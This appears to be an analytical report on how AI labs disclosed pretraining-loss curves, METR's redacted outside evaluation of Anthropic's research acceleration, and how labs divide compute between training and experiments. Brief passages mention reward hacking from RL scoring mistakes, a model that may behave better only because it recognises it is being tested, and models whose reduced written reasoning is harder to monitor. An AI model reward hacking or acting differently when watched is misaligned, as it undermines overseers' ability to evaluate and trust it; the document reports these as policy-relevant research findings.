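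Nearly all of the earlier improvement came at the start. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three years at 0.022 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but mostly through later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models emerged, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing.

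Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI neglected pretraining because a larger pretraining run, followed by reinforcement learning, would have taken too much time or too much of the compute the company needed for experiments.

The break in 2026 may therefore be a delayed catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that it coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply its accumulated improvements and use much more compute in a few quick steps. In gw's view, METR should have included this explanation and treated it as the leading one.

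AI systems may also have accelerated the research. Pachocki said in December that OpenAI's models helped researchers turn an idea into something that worked, but were not directing research programmes. The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different forecasts because OpenAI can use up a two-year backlog only once, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

A chart of loss against training compute would help separate these explanations. If larger runs caused most of the improvement, models trained with the same compute should have a similar loss whether OpenAI made them in 2024 or 2026. If better methods caused it, the newer models should have a lower loss. OpenAI plotted its figures only against dates, and Raschka asked for a chart against compute the day OpenAI published them. Such a chart would still not show whether people or AI systems had found the better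 methods.

### Whether the break is a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually makes tokens longer and harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, and the chart would understate progress in 2024. That would make the flat stretch look flatter, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later.

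Changes in the training data are a more serious concern. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it improves at nothing else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare models by their loss on a fixed text. They trained small models with combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If data matters this much at larger scales, OpenAI probably changed its training data considerably during the period its chart covers.

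In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The results for the three categories agreed closely, so a greater emphasis on code did not distort the comparison much for these models, though OpenAI could still have favoured code that resembles its own. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. That is reasonable given the size of the fall, but the exact factor of seven depends on a small sample and a handful of recent models.

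### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and described Anthropic's curve as "responding in kind". According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there until at least February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released when it published the curve. Anthropic also included three models it had not released, which it dated to August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

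机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The true speed-up may be smaller, because the November model had just finished training, while Anthropic may have held Mythos Preview for months before releasing it.

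Even a doubling is much less than OpenAI's factor of seven. This favours gw's explanation, because a backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI, while AI assistance should help both companies. The evidence is weak, however, since the two labs use different tests.

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 are not directly comparable, because each lab tests its models on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, and repetitive code is easier to predict. The labs also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two models give a file the same probability, with a total −ln p of 600. A lab that splits the file into 600 tokens reports a loss of 1.0, while a lab that splits it into 800 reports 0.75.

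The same difference also affects the slope of each curve, because dividing by more tokens makes every fall in loss smaller. A reader can compare when each lab sped up and by what factor, but not how many hundredths each lab's loss fell in a year. Ivanov avoided the problem by giving every model the same texts and correcting for token length. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same, but they would need a text that neither company had trained on, and they would probably not want to share their private code with each other.

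### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki also proposed that labs agree on limits tied partly to loss. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and a far better measure of capability than training compute, but he objects to basing limits on it.

A limit on loss would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning. As evidence, Kaplan cites models with similar losses but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

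| Model | Pretraining loss, on its own lab's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's newer models show the same problem on a smaller scale. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, 175.8 against 177.4.

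Ivanov estimated how fast progress would continue if loss stopped falling. Among his 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and he estimates that progress would continue at 35% to 75% of its usual speed.

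Judging by the Claude Sonnet models, a limit might slow progress even less. They gained 10.5 points in eight months with no change in loss. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 16.6 that Epoch AI found for the whole frontier. Reasoning training was new then, so the easiest gains were still available. But a lab that could no longer improve its pretraining would move staff and compute to reinforcement learning, and the labs behind Ivanov's models had no such need.

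Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade, because a lab can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A lab close to a limit could end pretraining differently and make up the difference in later training. It could also test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

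Customers do not pay for a low loss, so this kind of manipulation costs a lab almost nothing. To lower its score on the capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards manipulation as the most worrying of Kaplan's objections. It is less of a concern for the figures published so far, because no limit applied to them and companies seeking investors would rather show a steep improvement than hide one.

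Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can encourage reward hacking. OpenAI kept improving its models for nearly three years while its loss barely moved, which shows that labs can make this switch. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also expects that labs could spend the pause looking for better training methods.

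Kaplan compared four models that went through later training in the same batch to show that stronger pretraining may be safer. In Anthropic's automated tests, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The larger models, which had stronger pretraining, behaved better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason. Kaplan called the evidence suggestive. Mowshowitz thinks Kaplan still took the scores too literally, but agrees that more reinforcement learning makes models harder to align.

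Lower loss also creates a safety problem, because models that need less written reasoning are harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. Nobody has shown that monitors will improve quickly enough. The argument that labs would switch to reinforcement learning is therefore stronger than the argument that switching would make their models more dangerous.

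### What each lab gave away

OpenAI took the larger risk because it published first, with no promise of anything in return. Rivals learned that pretraining could still produce large gains and that OpenAI had a stronger model than any it was selling. They did not learn the size of any model, the data or compute used to train it, or the methods that reduced the loss. OpenAI also kept the test code private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

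Anthropic's published figures gave rivals a better idea of its position. Its unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That is about five months of progress at Epoch AI's rate for the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested it with publicly available settings and its own models with their best internal ones. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so OpenAI can roughly compare the two companies' best models but Anthropic cannot.

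Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and often far fewer. Competitors now know they can reach the frontier without an enormous final training run. Legislators can use the figure too, because laws in California and New York apply their strictest rules to models above 10^26 calculations.

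The exchange is modest evidence that one lab's openness can prompt another's. Anthropic had already published other measures in September, covering AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. But in early November it had most of the key evidence in METR's assessment redacted to avoid helping competitors. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, strongly suspected that the full assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published figures in December that it had considered too sensitive a month earlier, and OpenAI's disclosure is the most obvious reason for the change.

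Anthropic had other reasons to publish. Mowshowitz had publicly called on it to do so four days earlier, and Kaplan needed examples to argue that loss was a poor basis for a limit. The figures also showed investors that Anthropic had stronger models in reserve. A lab whose progress had stalled would have found it much harder to respond with similar figures.

The disclosures came late enough to protect some of each lab's lead. Anthropic revealed its August model in December, and in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, a delay that long gives a firm time to build a lead in secret. Anthropic plans to share more data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage, but neither company has committed to publishing each new model's loss by a fixed date.

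Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had published no comparable curve when Kaplan replied. Developers of open-weight models have less choice about disclosing their loss. If they release a model as it stood after pretraining, anyone with enough hardware can measure its loss, as Ivanov did for models with up to a trillion parameters. Google publishes far more papers than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has told its rivals less about its training progress than either, and it can study both of their curves without publishing its own.

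## What outside evaluators may see and say

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured pretraining loss on their own private code, so readers have to take both curves on trust. A lab can make such claims more believable without giving rivals the data by letting an independent body inspect the evidence and publish only its conclusions. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

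METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has carried out several such assessments. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later stressed that it had not audited either model, partly because it had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

### From access to publication

The evaluator first needs access. For a September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days to test the model. Most of the evidence therefore came from the company being assessed. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access much like an employee's, and can ask for internal data and question the staff who produced it.

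The evaluator must then keep what it learns secret. In February 2026 METR described a system with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers assessing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. It also asks them not to remark casually that no lab is close to some capability. These rules protect the labs but keep some of the best-informed people out of the public debate.

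The company usually reads a draft before publication, and its rights at this stage have varied widely. The table draws on METR's own statements, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026).

| METR's work | What the company could do |
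|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all the findings private |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Redact its own confidential information, or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
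| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information |

A company that can only redact a report can remove the facts that would persuade a reader, though it cannot turn a critical conclusion into a favourable one. The pilot report covers four companies. Since companies had the right to withdraw silently, a reader cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out because it disliked what METR was finding.

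Finally, an evaluator can disclose that material has been redacted. In the pilot, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. For the November assessment, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. An evaluator can also judge whether redactions are justified. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI systems and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

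### How fast Anthropic's research was going

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

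METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on them tracks capability in the wider world.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

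METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

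A doubling implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Better methods are only one source of progress, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments are equally important for finding new methods. With the same compute, tripling the rate of discovery then takes nine times the labour. These assumptions can be written as

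labour needed = (1 + (a − 1)/s)²

where a is the overall acceleration and s is the share of past progress that came from better methods. If s is between a half and two-thirds, a doubling requires 6 to 9 times the labour. Cotra allows a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

METR's uncertainty matters because, by the same formula, an acceleration of 1.3 would need only 2 to 3 times the labour, while an acceleration of 3 would need 16 to 25 times. AI would be a very good assistant in the first case and would be doing most of the work in the second.

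### What a reader can check

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below matches the public and private evidence to METR's main conclusions.

| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
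|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The trend in benchmark scores and the results of other analyses | Much of the other evidence of acceleration |
| AI caused most of the current acceleration | METR's estimate and its statement about training compute | METR's reasons for the estimate |
| No observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion alone | The analysis of bottlenecks |

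Outside evaluators can only partly check even the benchmark trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that much harder to believe, but outsiders cannot test those models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with fewer questions left that the models get wrong.

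Anthropic also withdrew one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its compute between capability and safety research. The company's own figure of 6% for safety research therefore remains unverified.

The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

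The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing that week said only that it might meet the threshold imminently. The public would not have known how close the judgment was if an outsider had not read both versions of the Risk Report.

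### The dispute over control

Three weeks before METR published its assessment, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

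Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets, especially if people who had worked inside one lab took information to another. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A person who knew about earlier dealings with the labs said that evaluators may need the information a lab most wants to protect in order to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

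Both companies disputed parts of this account, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, and that it kept a right to review and approve reports only from new firms, while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

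Anthropic's reply matches how it has acted more closely than what its contracts allow. A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review, although METR had worked with it for years. They also said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that none of their conclusions had changed. They had agreed to the review's terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, and expected different terms in future.

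The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR had two security incidents in 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR's *Updates* page reports that METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But banning evaluators from working at two labs would make the labs harder to compare, and METR's four-company pilot would have needed a separate team for each company. In that pilot, METR already tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the participants.

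### Depending on the company for access

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its weakness is that a company can refuse to give it access again.

METR said in its report on the pilot that the need for good relationships had influenced its decision to let companies leave silently and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. In November it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising Anthropic's redactions. One member of METR's Anthropic team had also declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

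METR has been critical despite its dependence. In May 2026 it said that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the report.

Anthropic plans to use several evaluators. It has engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October, it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to an earlier report that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm but admits that evaluation should not work this way.

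With several evaluators, Anthropic would find it harder to hide a bad finding by dropping the evaluator that made it, particularly if two of them examined the same question. But if Anthropic chooses them all, each has a reason to be easier to work with than the others. A second evaluator also wouldn't help readers much if Anthropic redacted the same evidence from both reports. Companies have pledged under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they could still choose lenient ones.

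### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

People accept a financial auditor's short opinion partly because auditors apply shared rules to the accounts, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so it is too early to rely on evaluators' verdicts without seeing the evidence. The November assessment supports this. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Another careful team might have interpreted it differently.

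There are still good reasons to take METR's main conclusion seriously. It contradicted what Anthropic had said publicly in August, so METR was not just repeating the company's position. It also seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People are less likely to misread ambiguous evidence as support for a conclusion they did not expect. However, Anthropic had some reason to welcome the conclusion, because a company about to sell shares benefits from a reputation for fast progress.

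A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, since the public analyses all suggest this. The factor of two is less certain, and the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is an informed guess that nobody outside the company can test. The claim about bottlenecks deserves the least weight, although it matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

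Anthropic could strengthen all of these conclusions without publishing its training methods. It could show the same evidence to a second team that had not seen METR's answer, or release the redacted passages once they were too old to help a rival. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Congress would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, as METR does.

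Redaction also protects a lab less than it seems to, because the published conclusions are useful to competitors. Any lab that was unsure whether to devote more of its compute to automated research now knows that METR examined Anthropic's private data and thinks such research is working.

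## Dividing computing power between larger models and research

A lab that believes in automated research still needs chips for it. Data centres take a long time to build, so a lab's supply of chips is roughly fixed over a few months. Suppose those chips provide 100 units of compute before the next model is due. The lab can use all 100 on one training run and get the strongest model its present methods allow, or it can use some on experiments to look for a better method and train the model with the rest.

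### What a larger training run buys

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave labs a formula for planning a training run, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and found that pretraining loss, L, roughly followed

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that depend on the training method and the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

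Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a lab that wants more parameters has to use less text. DeepMind trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With roughly the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula for loss gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tasks.

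The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, spread evenly over more parameters and more text, the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.86. Another tenfold increase would lower it only to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss that remains above E.

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered data from the Chinchilla paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. They estimated a and b at about 0.35 and 0.37, which means a tenfold increase helps slightly more. Labs also stopped following the recommended balance, because the formula covers only the computing power used in training. A small model is cheaper to run for customers, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the formula suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900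 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

The formula's largest gap is that it omits reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress after 2024. It also assumes a fixed training method, although a lab can use experiments to find better data and designs, which can lower the whole curve.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab's methods become twice as efficient, 100 units of compute produce a model that would previously have needed 200. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of the growth of effective compute.

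Suppose the lab spends 40 of its 100 units on experiments and has 60 left for training. The experiments pay for themselves in the next model only if

60 × efficiency gain > 100

so efficiency has to rise more than 1.67 times. In general, a lab that spends a fraction x of its compute on experiments needs a gain of more than 1/(1 − x). Spending 10% requires a gain of only 1.11, but spending 80% requires a gain of 5.

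A lab may still be right to accept a smaller gain, because it can reuse a better method. If the 40 units raise efficiency by a factor of 1.5, the next model gets 90 units of effective compute, less than the 100 it would have had without the experiments. But the model after that gets 150 units from the same chips, even if the lab does no further research. If the stock of chips has quadrupled by then, as Anthropic's compute spending now does each year, the lab has 600 effective units instead of 400.

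Some gains do not carry over, because the method helps small models but fails on large ones, or because it belongs to a design that the lab later abandons. Experiments can also catch a mistake before it ruins an expensive run, a benefit that the sum does not include.

AI agents can help researchers improve efficiency, but they also need chips to run on, which raises the gain that the lab has to achieve. If agents use another 5 units, 55 remain for training and the threshold rises from 1.67 to 1.82. If they help researchers double efficiency, the next model gets 110 effective units, compared with 90 without the agents. If they improve the gain only from 1.5 to 1.6, the model gets 88, which is 2 fewer than without them.

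### What the labs have disclosed

No lab has published a full account of how it uses its compute. The available figures cover different periods and categories, so they cannot be added together or used to rank the labs.

| Company and period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final training runs, as a share of R&D compute spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | The same | 22.6% |
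| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | The same | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Serving customers, as a share of all compute spending | under a third |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research, as a share of R&D compute | about 6% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Extra compute for safety monitoring | 20% |

The shares for final training runs are estimates that Epoch AI published in March 2026. Epoch AI counts the pretraining and later training of a released model as its final run, but excludes the trial runs ("derisking runs") that prepare for it. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

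The three companies spent very different amounts on R&D compute over the periods in the table: about $5 billion for OpenAI, $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of its Hailuo video models, and it drops to about 12% without them. The estimates also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

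These shares are hard to explain if labs care only about their next model. Suppose efficiency grows in proportion to experiment compute raised to some power g. The best share of compute to use on experiments for one model is then g/(1 + g). Using 40% is best if g is two-thirds, which means that doubling experiment compute raises efficiency by 59%. Using 90% is best only if g is 9, in which case doubling experiment compute would multiply efficiency by 512. OpenAI must have expected much of its research to improve later models, or used much of the 90% for things other than the search for better methods, such as synthetic data, which improves a model directly.

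Epoch AI also looked for signs that followers need less compute for experiments because they learn from the leaders. If so, they should be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the data neither support nor refute the idea that a leader's published research saves its rivals much of the compute needed for experiments.

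Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D. The breakdown Downing describes does not separate final training runs from experiments. Comparison with OpenAI is also complicated because Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon and Google use to sell access to Claude, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Including or excluding this compute can change an estimate by 10% to 25%, and a lab may be unable to move those chips to research.

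The 6% for safety research comes from measurements Anthropic published in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that a second figure, 12%, is safety research's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. It is easy to misread as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

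OpenAI's 20% is the additional compute that OpenAI uses to monitor its models for safety, and it includes no research into new safety methods. Anthropic's 6% is for safety research, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI did three times as much safety work.

OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure computing environments after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, in August 2026, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads it analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

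### Compute or ideas

How much a lab gains from moving chips into experiments depends on whether it has enough good ideas to test. Small labs have shown that ideas can make up for some missing compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which devised more efficient methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips pushes such labs to try risky methods that might save a great deal of compute. A lab with a huge training run would lose more if an untested method failed, so it may keep to proven ones.

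Barnett catalogued 36 improvements and estimated that about half would have been possible even if no developer could use more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. This also suggests that many advances depend more on ideas than on compute. But the estimate counts minor tricks and major advances equally. Epoch AI points out that testing whether a method still works at large scale takes a lot of compute, which gives the big labs an advantage.

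Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which both matter:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone by 37%. Ten times the labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. Automation also makes chips more valuable to researchers. Under the formula, an extra chip adds 46% more to research once labour has doubled, so a lab has good reason to move chips to research from other uses.

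Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did just that, so METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the company's acceleration is too high. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the lab also increases its research compute K times, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then drops from 80% to 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments.

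This depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for research. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, relays the main objection that each additional chip probably costs more than the last. The marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI's share to return to 80%. Such a steep rise is possible for a company that has to take chips away from paying customers.

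The disagreement is partly about what to count as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made it more useful, METR could fairly count the effect of that compute as part of AI's share. The distinction matters more for policy because, on Tadepalli's account, a rule that stopped labs from expanding their research compute would remove nearly half of AI's apparent contribution. Tadepalli favours such rules.

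Accounts from inside the labs suggest that the bottleneck is no longer writing code. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who no longer felt held back by code, only by "ideas & compute". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at the company could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, although experiments per researcher reached a record in August.

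Compute probably limits the large labs more than it did two years ago, because testing an idea now takes less human work. But agents can fill any number of chips with unnecessary experiments, so a rise in the number of experiments doesn't mean that labs have more good ideas.

### Rivals for the same chips, or partners

Over a few weeks, larger models and automated research compete for chips, because a chip that is training a model cannot also run an experiment or an agent. A lab can move chips from one use to the other quickly. During one week in August, OpenAI restricted its most capable models, and most of the compute they had been using went to other work. Limits on a single model or training run may therefore redirect a lab's compute without reducing how much it uses.

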